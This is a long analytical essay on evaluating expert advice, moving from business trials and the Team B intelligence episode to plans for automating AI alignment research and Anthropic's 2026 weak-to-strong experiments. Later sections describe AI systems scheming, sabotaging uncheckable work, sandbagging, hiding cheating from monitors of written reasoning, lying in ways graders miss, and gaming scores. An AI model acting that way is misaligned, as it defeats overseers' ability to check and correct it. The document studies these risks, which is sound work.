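Every treatment plant's score fell after 2011, often because a new manager had arrived. The control plants' scores fell too, so visiting only the treatment plants could have given the false impression that the advice was wearing off. The gap between the averages shrank from 20 points to 14, but after adjusting for where each plant had started, the researchers put the effect at about 20 points in both years. Before going back, the seven researchers and consultants, who knew the firms well, had each written down the scores they expected. On average, their predictions were too low for every group of plants.

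Executives at the treatment firms copied the new practices into their other plants, which by 2017 scored as well as the plants where the consultants had worked. If the researchers had compared plants within the same firm, they would have found no difference in 2017 and might have concluded that the advice had failed. They avoided this by assigning whole firms to treatment or control.

In the follow-up, the team could no longer measure productivity directly because firms were reluctant to share financial data and the budget covered only two months of consultants' time. It instead counted looms per employee and inferred that workers in the treatment firms were about 35% more productive than they would have been without the extra help. With only 17 firms, all of these estimates are rough, but the follow-up is still good evidence that advice can have effects that last for most of a decade.

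### Decisions that trials leave out

Both trials were possible because there was a group of similar firms to study and somebody could afford the losses if the advice was bad. A bad suggestion might cost a Kenyan café a few weeks' profit, and if the Indian advice had failed, the researchers would have wasted their consulting budget. The researchers could also measure financial results or output within months.

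Neither trial tested the large decisions that people usually mean by strategy. The consultants in India advised firms on how to weave cotton more efficiently, not on whether to keep weaving it. A firm rarely makes that choice, and a wrong answer could ruin it, so few owners would let a researcher choose for them at random.

A trial also measures what happens when some firms get advice and most of their competitors don't. A car wash that stocks a better detergent may win customers from the one across the road, but it loses that advantage if its competitor stocks the same detergent. Advice that worked in a trial can therefore help firms less once they all follow it.

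These problems are harder for governments. There was only one United States and one Soviet Union, so nobody could run an experiment comparing what happened when America rearmed with what happened when it didn't.

### Team B

In 1976 George Bush, then director of central intelligence, agreed to let three outside teams examine the same intelligence on Soviet nuclear strategy that the government's own analysts used. A board of presidential advisers suspected that the official estimates had understated the threat from the Soviet arms build-up. Two teams worked on technical questions about air defences and missile accuracy. The third, which became famous as Team B, studied Soviet objectives under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

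Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), argues that the official estimates suffered from "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. According to the report, the estimates treated Soviet nuclear forces as mainly defensive. They stated that Moscow wanted enough weapons to deter an attack and would welcome superiority over the United States, but had until recently thought superiority was out of reach. Team B concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking as much superiority as they could get and believed a country could fight and win a nuclear war. It warned that the Soviet threat might peak between about 1980 and 1983.

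Pipes (1986) later defended the report in *Team B*, where he argues that nobody can interpret weapons without some view of their owner's purpose. A knife means something different in the hands of a gang leader than in those of a chef. Analysts could count missiles by satellite but had to get their view of Soviet purposes elsewhere, and Pipes thought they should have paid more attention to what Soviet officers wrote for one another.

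Team B had a good case against the older estimates. In 1964 the official analysts saw no reason to believe that the Soviet Union wanted to match the number of American long-range missiles. By 1967–68 they accepted that it might want to, and by 1974–75 they were considering whether it wanted superiority. Their errors were all in the same direction, which is a good reason to question the assumptions behind them.

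Team B's own work had obvious weaknesses. Its members had at most twelve weeks, and the organisers had deliberately picked people who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than most intelligence analysts. The report acknowledges both. It also describes what Soviet leaders were trying to achieve but doesn't estimate their chances of success, which a government would also need to know when deciding how much to spend on defence.

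### What emerged after the Cold War

American fears in the late 1970s centred on a "window of vulnerability", a period when Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most of America's land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) re-examined the Soviet build-up using evidence that became available after the Cold War. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Soviet Missile Threat* (2008) quotes Podvig's main conclusions that the missile programme could not seriously threaten American strategic forces and that the Soviet Union had neither a plan for winning a nuclear war nor the means to do it.

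This is strong evidence against Team B's picture of a country preparing to fight and win. It doesn't fully vindicate the official analysts, because Podvig's criticism applies to American assessments generally. The older estimates had also been wrong about how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, so an analyst could have underestimated their number in 1964 and overestimated their capabilities in 1976.

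Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst and diplomat, gives the harshest verdict. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter in a retrospective published by the CIA, he holds that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong. He also thinks it should have been obvious from the start that a separate panel could not usefully analyse another country's objectives. Defenders put more weight on the faults that Team B found in the analysts' methods. *From the Archives* (2025), published by NIPP, a think tank sympathetic to Team B, argues that some of these faults still distort American assessments of rival states.

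These verdicts partly concern different questions. Team B could have been right that analysts relied too much on American assumptions and wrong about what Soviet leaders wanted. On Soviet capabilities, the later evidence supports Team B's critics. Intentions are harder to settle, because officers in most countries study how to win wars that their governments hope to avoid. The same Soviet military textbook could reflect a plan for conquest or ordinary professional caution. Podvig's evidence makes such a plan unlikely, but it can't show what Soviet leaders would have done with a decisive advantage, since they never had one.

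### Advice that changes its own outcome

A defender of Team B could also say that the danger passed because the United States responded to it. The summary of *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* attributes the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s largely to the sense of vulnerability. If a government acts on a warning and the disaster doesn't happen, the warning may have been false, or the government's response may have prevented the disaster.

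Imagine a hawk who puts the chance of an attack at 60% if the country doesn't rearm and 5% if it does. A dove puts the same chances at 2% and 1%. If the country doesn't rearm and peace lasts, the result favours the dove by

0.98 / 0.40 ≈ 2.5 to 1

But if the country rearms and peace lasts, the result favours the dove by only

0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04 to 1

A government that rearms on the hawk's advice gives up most of the evidence that could have shown the hawk was wrong. Rearming may still be right, since a government can't be expected to risk an attack to learn who gives good advice.

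Advice can also bring about the outcome it predicts. If one country arms because it expects hostility, its rival may arm in response, giving both more reason to expect hostility. The summary of Podvig's article links America's sense of vulnerability to both the arms build-up and the rise in Cold War tension. A hawk could have cited that tension as proof of having been right, much like the physician who spread typhoid while testing his hunches about it.

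Some claims are easier to check because acting on them can't change whether they are true. What a Soviet missile could do in 1976 did not depend on what the United States built in 1982, so evidence about Soviet weapons could undermine the "window of vulnerability" decades later. Whether the American build-up prevented anything remains an open question. *Team B: The trillion dollar experiment*, a 1993 article, set out to examine how much of the build-up was due to Team B, but that is also unclear.

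### A good bet that loses

When results are slow or ambiguous, people can still judge a decision by the reasoning and information behind it. This is often fairer too, because a good decision can turn out badly. Suppose a manager can spend £1 million on a product that has a 60% chance of bringing in £3 million and a 40% chance of bringing in nothing. The expected profit in millions of pounds is

0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8

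It is a good bet for a company that can afford to lose the whole million, which will happen 40% of the time. If the chance of success were only 10%, the expected result would be a loss of £0.7 million, but one in ten managers who made that bet would still succeed and look brilliant.

Now suppose that 100 managers make the good bet and another 100 make the bad one. On average, 130 will lose money, including 40 who decided well, and 70 will make money, including 10 who decided badly. A company that fired everyone who lost money would get rid of 90 bad decision-makers along with 40 good ones. The result of a single bet is therefore rather weak evidence about the decision.

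Judging the reasoning avoids this unfairness but requires someone to check the 60% estimate. A manager may have based it on the sales of fifty similar products or may just have felt optimistic. In business there are sometimes enough similar cases to tell the difference, and a company that makes many such bets will eventually see how often they succeed. Team B gave neither a probability nor a set of similar cases for its central claim.

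American senators argued over this problem little more than a year after the exercise. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) reviewed how both sides had worked but declined to judge which was right about the Soviet Union. It approved of outside review and found that the two technical teams had made useful contributions, with real give-and-take. But it concluded that the choice of members for the team on Soviet objectives had predetermined the result, and it faulted the intelligence agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous and articulate opponents.

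Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy, so nobody could judge the estimates without deciding what was true. His objection had merit, because a balanced panel with careful procedures can still be wrong, as physicists were about the aether. But he wanted that judgment in 1978, when outsiders could not inspect the Soviet evidence needed to make it.

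Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan proposed judging each approach by how well it had predicted and explained recent events. He thought the official estimates had failed that test over the previous dozen years. He also defended the choice of members, arguing that the exercise was meant to challenge a consensus. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 might have recruited people who doubted the "missile gap", an earlier scare about Soviet superiority. Moynihan's test is reasonable for forecasts of how many missiles a country will build, but less useful for claims about why it builds them, since someone can predict the number correctly and still misread the motive.

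Senator Gary Hart thought the exercise was cover for a political effort to make the official estimates gloomier. If he was right, the process was seriously flawed whether or not the gloomier view was correct. The team's lopsided membership was another flaw, and officials could have seen it before the team started writing. It gave them a reason to treat the conclusions as the strongest case for one side, but it didn't show that the other side was right.

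The committee recommended broader panels. It also wanted estimates to set out the assumptions, evidence and reasoning behind competing views, and to note new findings that showed past estimates were wrong. Such records would have made it easier to tell later which assumptions had failed. They would have been less help to officials in 1976, who had to set defence spending about thirty years before Podvig's article appeared.

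## The proposal to hand alignment research to AI

The officials who read Team B's report had to weigh expert advice on a question they couldn't settle themselves. AI developers may soon be in the same position, with AI systems as the experts. They hope to use these systems for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. If that research is wrong and nobody notices, developers could rely on it to build a very powerful system that they can't control.

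### A system good enough to start with

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, set out the proposal in 2022. He thought people might never work out on their own how to align AI systems much more capable than themselves. They could instead aim to build an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up alignment research. Its research would help people align a more capable system, which could then do better research. Leike called the first system a minimal viable product (MVP), a business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use.

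This system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human researchers, because it could work faster and try more things at once. It wouldn't need the open internet, and it wouldn't have to reveal everything it knew as long as it sometimes told people something useful. Leike thought the field had more good projects than people to work on them, and an AI researcher would let organisations turn money and computing power into progress.

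The proposal depends on people recognising good research that they didn't produce. Leike found it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with one. He imagined asking a future model for a hundred ideas, or a million, and keeping the best. He added that if people can't evaluate alignment proposals, they are in trouble with or without AI, since they won't adopt good proposals from human colleagues either.

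Leike also acknowledged that a system that can do alignment researchers' work might speed up AI progress in general even more, because they spend much of their time on the same tasks as other AI researchers. He expected companies to automate ordinary AI research anyway.

### From a four-year plan to a research intern

OpenAI took up the idea in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, that would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The team got four years and a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to have AI systems help judge work that people find hard to judge, to search automatically for bad behaviour, and to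 train some misaligned models on purpose to see whether its tests caught them.

A footnote to the announcement defined success as a solution backed by evidence and arguments that convinced the machine-learning and safety community. Expert agreement is a sensible requirement, but experts can agree on something false, as physicists once did about the aether.

The interviewer in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) summarised the plan as building a trustworthy AI researcher and using it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the approach was "pretty likely going to work", partly because evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024 after both its leaders had left, but kept trying to automate research.

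In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) restated the aim as safely building an automated AI researcher, an aim that covers AI research in general. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has reached an earlier goal, a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. By March 2028, OpenAI wants a system that can set its own research questions. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday. That figure doesn't measure how much of the work was worth doing.

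OpenAI's staff have kept the judgments that are hardest to check. According to the company, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. They hand over very little high-level planning to agents. In more than half of the cases where agents succeeded at a task lasting four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once.

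The company also admits that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AI that improves itself with little human help. On the same day, its chief scientist published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay about the dangers. Kahn reports that Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences, but also says that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Kahn finds this circular. Leike's original proposal is open to the same objection, because developers must trust an AI system's research before they know how to make AI trustworthy. The proposal avoids this circularity only if people can check the research. Anthropic has also begun testing how well AI can do such work, in its 2026 experiments on automated alignment researchers.

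### The client who can't judge the expert

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the weak point will be the person who asks for the research. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) starts from a comedy sketch in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can draw them, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks anyone who hands alignment research to an AI system is in that client's position and is probably very ignorant.

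The client needs some expertise to choose an expert. Wentworth quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who says that only good programmers can tell which programmers are good, and that managers with bad taste can't pick a good designer from a portfolio. With AI, choosing an expert means training or prompting a model to behave like one. A developer who can't tell expert writing on alignment from confident nonsense will reward both.

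The client also has to ask for the right thing and understand the reply. Wentworth imagines someone asking GPT-3, a 2020 model that mostly continued whatever text it was given, whether people will be happy with the results of a plan. The model produces whatever would usually follow that question on the internet. A colleague looks inside the model and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss decides to trust the answer, even though it has nothing to do with the plan. Developers now train models to answer questions, so this exact mistake is out of date, but Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler.

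Finally, the client has to notice when something has gone wrong. People usually get better at delegating by trial and error, but a client who can't see a failure can't learn from it. The Kenyan business owners who followed bad AI advice could at least see their monthly profits. A laboratory that accepts a flawed argument about a future system might see nothing unusual until it builds the system.

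Wentworth considers better software design as a remedy. In a story he retells, pilots kept retracting the landing gear while landing because its lever was next to an identical one for the wing flaps. Putting a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever fixed this. But the designer had to know which mistake to prevent, and for alignment that again takes an expert. His main advice is therefore that people who hope to delegate alignment research should learn more about alignment themselves. He thinks even partial knowledge helps, so his argument is about how much a client can gain from delegation and doesn't rule it out.

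### Yudkowsky's objection and Christiano's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had made a stronger claim in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He argued that people could not check any AI system's plan for a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to save the world from dangerous AI, before carrying it out. The system would consider options that people don't, and the results would depend on parts of the world that nobody fully understands. If people could foresee all the plan's effects, they would hardly need the AI.

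Yudkowsky compares the reader of such a plan to someone in the thirteenth century with the design of an air conditioner. Even if the design were complete and honest, that reader wouldn't see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics nobody knew then. But the reader could build the machine and feel the cold air. The comparison therefore supports his argument only where testing the plan is too dangerous, as he believes it is with very powerful AI.

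Yudkowsky also thinks the alignment field has no reliable way to recognise real progress, so he expects that another billion dollars would mostly produce noise. He later remarked that people had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, and still couldn't tell who was right, even though both were honest humans.

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, replied that in practical research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gave no examples there, but when readers asked for some, one participant offered several: a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one, people can test a quantum computer that they couldn't have built, and it is far easier to see that general relativity fits the evidence than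 to invent it. Others answered with cases where checking had failed, such as Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years before someone found the flaw. Several people also pointed out that verification gets much harder when the author is trying to deceive the checker, as in fraud or espionage.

The two men also disagree about how much anyone can learn beforehand. Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first try that really matters, but he thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before then. He expects AI systems to be useful for alignment research well before they are catastrophically dangerous. But he concedes that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it. He also thinks people will have to rely on careful reasoning instead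 of feedback for some of the highest-level questions. This concession is important because such reasoning is the kind of work that people find hardest to check.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Christiano to how easy it is to verify a solution. He guesses that Christiano thinks it is generally easy. When Wentworth adopts that assumption for the sake of argument, he arrives at most of Christiano's other views. If he is right, evidence on how well people check research they couldn't have done themselves would do more to settle the dispute than further argument about AI.

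### Why ordinary delegation usually works

A reviewer of Wentworth's post accepts many of his points but thinks he passed over the main reason for hope, which is that people can understand ideas they could never have come up with themselves. If people lacked this ability, someone who had solved alignment would be no better at convincing others than someone with a wrong solution. The reviewer suggests training an AI system to explain its answers as helpfully as possible, but nobody could be sure that it would explain alignment as honestly as subjects where its trainers could check its answers. The reviewer also worries that a reckless laboratory would ask its AI for a plan and get a reckless one.

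People also often delegate work they don't understand. Patients can't judge a surgeon's technique, and most homeowners know little about wiring, yet surgery and electrical work usually succeed. These are counterexamples if Wentworth means that an ignorant client can't delegate at all.

But such clients depend heavily on feedback that other people have gathered. Hospitals count deaths and complications, examiners license electricians, and an unhappy customer can ask a second expert what went wrong. A patient doesn't need to understand surgery because thousands of earlier patients have shown which operations work. Nobody has aligned a superintelligent AI system, so the client has no earlier results to rely on, and a second expert would also be guessing. Wentworth's argument is therefore too strong for surgery and wiring, but it fits advice about systems that don't exist yet.

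### Easier to evaluate doesn't mean safe to accept

Readers of Leike's 2022 post argued about whether evaluation is easier than generation, and Leike replied by separating a strong version of the claim from a weak one. The strong claim is that people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least won't accept any bad ones. He thought this was probably false, though it might hold for the first AI systems able to do useful alignment research. He was optimistic about the weak claim, which is that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them.

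An example shows how far apart the two claims are. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are sound. Reviewers accept half of the sound ones and only 1% of the rest:

10 × 0.5 = 5 sound proposals accepted

990 × 0.01 ≈ 10 unsound proposals accepted

The reviewers have raised the share of sound proposals from 1% to about a third, far better than they could have done by writing proposals themselves. The weak claim is true of them, but a laboratory that acts on an accepted proposal will still be wrong about two times in three. If stricter reviewers accepted only one sound proposal in ten but never a bad one, the laboratory could trust whatever they accepted and ask the AI for more proposals if it wanted more. Leike similarly said that rejecting good work matters much less than accepting bad work, because computing power can make up for the rejections.

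His idea of keeping the best of a million proposals depends on the reviewers in the same way. As with a laboratory's backlog of hypotheses, if reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.3 with true value, the top scorer among 100 proposals will on average score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but its true value will be only 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 standard deviations above the mean. The top scorer among a million will score about 4.9 and have a true value of about 1.5. The larger search finds a better proposal, but the score overstates its value by more. If developers also train the AI to get high scores, it may learn to please reviewers without improving the research, which would lower the correlation.

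One critic of Leike's post used a counting argument to try to show that this problem is severe. The critic supposed that 2²⁰⁰ short texts would look like promising alignment proposals to a reviewer and that 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct. An AI system that picked one of these texts at random would be right with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰. These numbers are invented. Another participant objected that the same argument would rule out success by human researchers, who do sometimes get things right, and proposed asking instead whether it is easier to fool a reviewer or to do good work. Fooling the reviewer is probably easier if the review is short, but good work may soon become the easier way to pass if the review is long and includes well-informed critics.

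Another critic gave the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Designing it may have taken a tenth of the effort that people had already spent learning which attacks a cipher must resist, and still nobody has proved that it is secure. Evaluation can look easy because earlier researchers did most of the work, but alignment is a young field with much less earlier work to draw on.

Another reply addressed Leike's point that unreliable reviewers would be a problem for human proposals too. A human colleague makes honest mistakes, but nobody has trained the colleague on millions of examples to produce whatever reviewers like. People accept a colleague's proposal partly because they trust the colleague.

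### Judging the work or judging its source

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built an analysis on this difference in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). In his terms, *output-focused evaluation* means judging a piece of work by examining the work itself, and *process-focused evaluation* means judging it by what is known about the person or system that produced it. For example, someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can work through its equations, or look into the professors who wrote it and the experts who reviewed it.

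Most evaluation mixes the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent such a good story. A superintelligent Bob could, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. A manager's code review may catch honest mistakes but miss a bug that an employee has carefully hidden.

We usually have good reason to think human researchers are trying to do good work. We often have less reason to think so of an AI system, so Carlsmith warns that AI research may need closer checking than human research of the same quality. Even without a hidden plan, a system may flatter the evaluator's opinions, cheat on the test, or produce work that the evaluator doesn't know what to think of.

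Process-focused evaluation of AI relies heavily on studying how a system generalises, meaning how it behaves on tasks unlike its training tasks. Suppose people can check answers to physics problems of difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. Good results would be some evidence that it will do well on level 3. Developers could also train a system to imitate a researcher they trust, closely enough that they would trust its work on new questions.

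Another option is to look for the system's aims in its internal workings or its written reasoning, but the written reasoning is becoming less useful. According to Kahn, Pachocki warned that advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning, and that some can now finish complicated tasks without writing any.

### What kind of check is available

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can judge it at the time they need to:

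| Kind of research | What evaluators ask | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | Did the score improve? | Predicting text more accurately, reducing how often a model cheats |
| Normal science | Was the experiment sound? Does the theory fit the data and predict new results? Is the mathematics correct? | Biology, physics, testing whether auditors can find a hidden objective in a model |
| Conceptual research | Is the argument convincing? | Philosophy, futurism, theories of how future AI could become dangerous |

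This sorting does not depend on how much thought the research took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. A forecast can move from one category to another. In 1997 people could only argue about which countries would have nuclear weapons by 2022, but today they can look up the answer.

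Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science and a poor one of judging conceptual research, where experts often disagree for centuries. Philosophers do agree fairly well on which papers are good. That agreement may be enough to train an AI system to write papers as good as the best human ones, but it doesn't show that the papers' conclusions are true.

His confidence in normal science needs some qualification. The two NeurIPS committees often disagreed, even though many of the papers they judged reported experiments. Experimental fields correct such mistakes over time, as other researchers repeat the work and build on it. A laboratory that has to judge thousands of AI-written papers in a few months will get less help from this slow correction than physicists have had.

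### Experiments first

Carlsmith proposes that developers automate experimental alignment research first and then use it to make conceptual research easier to check. For example, they could keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields arrive at those results with the system's help. They could also put deliberate mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure whether AI help lets readers find them. Or they could build a simulated society, ask for forecasts of its future, and run it forward to check them. In each test, the researchers know the right answer or can soon find it out, so they can measure whether a way of evaluating work succeeds.

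Carlsmith doesn't think the plan is circular. Someone could build an AI system that does good physics without first doing much physics, and he is cautiously optimistic that developers can likewise build one that does good conceptual research, mostly through experiments. The weak point is moving from test cases to real ones, because a method that catches planted mistakes in philosophy papers may miss mistakes that arise naturally in a theory about future AI.

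Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies also want AI that can do biology or plan business strategy, and so will have to solve many of the same evaluation problems. But a company can repeat a failed training run, while people who accept a flawed argument that a dangerous system is safe may not get a second chance. Companies can also eventually judge whether AI has become more capable by whether customers pay for it. One critic of automated alignment notes that alignment has no such measure, so people have only their own fallible judgment.

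The argument so far assumes that the AI system is not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, which is called scheming. A scheming system could behave perfectly on every task that people can check and sabotage the rest, so people could learn little from its record. It could also deliberately do mediocre work. Scientists have a good record of judging one another's research, but few have had to deal with colleagues who were trying to lead the whole field astray, so it is unclear whether they could withstand a scheming system.

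Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the first systems able to do top-level alignment research won't scheme, and that developers could detect or prevent scheming if it arises. As a last resort, developers could give possible schemers only work that people can check very thoroughly, which would mostly mean experiments. He finds this option frightening and would want it to be temporary. He also thinks automated research won't help enough if companies leave too little time for it, so he wants them to be able to slow down.

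### The judgments inside an experiment

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks it draws the line between experiments and concepts in the wrong place. The commenter had found two figures for how quickly nerve cells reabsorb certain chemical signals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. The commenter believes the shorter figure measures how long the chemical takes to leave the gap between cells, and that the researchers assumed the cells had reabsorbed it when most of it had drifted away. Someone who trusted only experiments could repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers, and attribute the difference to the complexity of biology. To find the mistake, a person has to ask whether the measurement shows what the researchers think it does, and running an experiment doesn't automatically lead anyone to ask that.

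Carlsmith agreed that having such a thought is conceptual work. But his category depends on how people can evaluate a claim, and they can test this one once an AI system has suggested it. For instance, they could block reabsorption and see whether the chemical still disappears in a millisecond.

The commenter objected that a person can usually check an AI system's claim that a paper has a certain flaw, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that the same is true when developers ask AI for better model designs, so this gives no special reason to expect alignment research to be harder, as long as the system isn't hiding things. The commenter roughly agreed but doubted that present training methods would produce AI that is good at finding such flaws in any science.

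Planted mistakes can at least show how much it means when an AI reviewer finds nothing wrong. Suppose that half of all papers have a serious flaw, and that the reviewer catches 90% of flaws and never raises a false alarm. If it approves a paper, the chance that the paper is flawed is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

But if it catches only 20% of the flaws that occur naturally, because they are subtler than the planted ones, the chance is

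(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%

and its approval means very little. To find out which figure applies, somebody has to discover natural flaws by other means.

### An example: will the training method still work?

Suppose an AI system writes a paper about a training method meant to stop models from lying to users. It has tested the method on six models of increasing capability, and in each, the share of answers that graders mark as lies fell from 8% to 2%. The paper concludes that the method will still work on models far more capable than any that exist.

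Other researchers can rerun the code and check the arithmetic, so nobody has to trust the author on those points. It is harder to say what the 2% means, because graders don't catch every lie. The measured rate is the true rate of lying multiplied by the share of lies that graders catch. Before training, it might be

10% × 0.8 = 8%

After training, at least two explanations fit the result:

2.5% × 0.8 = 2%

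10% × 0.2 = 2%

The method removed three-quarters of the lies on the first and none on the second, where the models learned to lie in ways that graders miss. This worry is realistic, as Carlsmith cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model not to show bad intentions in its written reasoning, and the training hid the model's cheating without removing it.

A client who never thinks of the second explanation will count the paper as a success, as Wentworth fears. But a critic or another AI system could point it out, and the client would need only a few lines of multiplication to follow it. The client could then have the trained models tell known lies and count how many the graders catch. If the graders still catch 80%, the first explanation looks much more plausible, though lies told on request may be easier to spot than a model's own. To check this paper, the client needs to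 understand the problem, as Wentworth says, but doesn't need to be able to do the research.

The conclusion about future models is harder to check. Researchers could hide the results for the most capable model and try to predict them from the other five. They could also ask the AI author to write similar papers about older models, using only what people knew at the time, and compare its predictions with what happened. With many training methods and models, these tests could give the author a useful track record within months. Carlsmith's approach would work well here.

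But every one of these tests uses a model whose lies people can still catch fairly often. The paper's conclusion is about models that may be much better at deceiving graders. Suppose that such a model still lies in 10% of its answers and graders catch only one lie in a hundred. The measured rate is then

10% × 0.01 = 0.1%

which would look like the method's best result so far. Researchers could repeat the test with lies told on request, but a model that is scheming could tell obvious ones and keep the better ones for itself. The client would then have to decide whether to trust the model before being able to trust the test.

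## Anthropic's 2026 experiments with automated alignment researchers

In 2026 Anthropic tried the easier part of this proposal in two studies. AI agents did alignment research on problems where a computer could score each attempt, so people didn't have to rely on the agents' own reports of how well a method worked. Jan Leike, who made the proposal in 2022, co-wrote the first study.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

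Developers may have to train AI systems on questions that no person can answer reliably. Researchers study a small-scale version of this problem, *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weak model takes the person's place. The weak model labels a set of examples, some incorrectly, and researchers train a stronger model on those labels. The stronger model has already learned a lot in earlier training, so it may learn the task without copying all of the weak model's mistakes.

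Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study from April 2026, asked whether AI agents could find better ways to do this. The teacher was a model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer one with four billion. There were three sets of questions, each with two possible answers: which of two chatbot replies people prefer, whether an answer to a mathematics problem is right, and whether a program is correct. The researchers scored each method by its *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

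PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy that the student reaches when it learns from the correct labels instead of the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that learns from the teacher and reaches 64.6% has recovered

(64.6 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.23

of the gap, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 0.97. A student that ends up at 56%, below its teacher, scores −0.2.

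The researchers could calculate this score only because they had the correct answers, which they hid from the agents. In the situation the experiment imitates, nobody would have those answers, so nobody could measure the student's accuracy or the ceiling.

### Nine agents and 800 hours

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat questions, and their best PGR was 0.23. They then gave the same problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could propose ideas and train models in its own workspace, share findings and code with the others, and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents' best method reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

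The agents had advantages that make it hard to tell how much better they were at research than the two human researchers. If the humans worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents also started with the code for the humans' methods and could invent new ones. But a laboratory can buy another 800 hours of agents' work far more easily than it can hire people to do the same amount.

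Many of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and scored 0.68. Another, which scored 0.75, kept only the examples whose labels best matched how the strong model already grouped similar examples. Several methods came from directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. The researchers could still follow the methods, and needed far less time to understand and check them than they would have needed to devise them. That supports Leike's view that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it, at least when each idea comes with a reliable score.

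People also influenced what the agents explored. Each agent received a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as studying the model's internal workings or changing how much weight each example got. Without these, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. The agents did much worse when the team had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, partly because many ideas that sounded good didn't work. Reviewers had earlier been disappointed in the same way by AI-written research ideas once people carried them out.

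### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

A method could score well on the chat questions by exploiting some peculiarity of that dataset, so the researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to the mathematics and coding questions, changing only the methods' settings. The top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

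The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The model improved by half a point, which could be chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues it was one of several top methods and had scored 0.78 on the chat questions, not 0.97. The researchers tested only one idea, and they suspect that they drew out the larger model's own opinions too crudely. There is therefore no evidence that the agents' methods work on large models, but this result doesn't show that they fail.

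Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually help train agents to judge fuzzier work, such as research plans. But the researchers used correct answers to discover that the second method had failed on code, and they would have no such answers for research plans, so a similar failure there might go unnoticed.

### How the agents gamed the score

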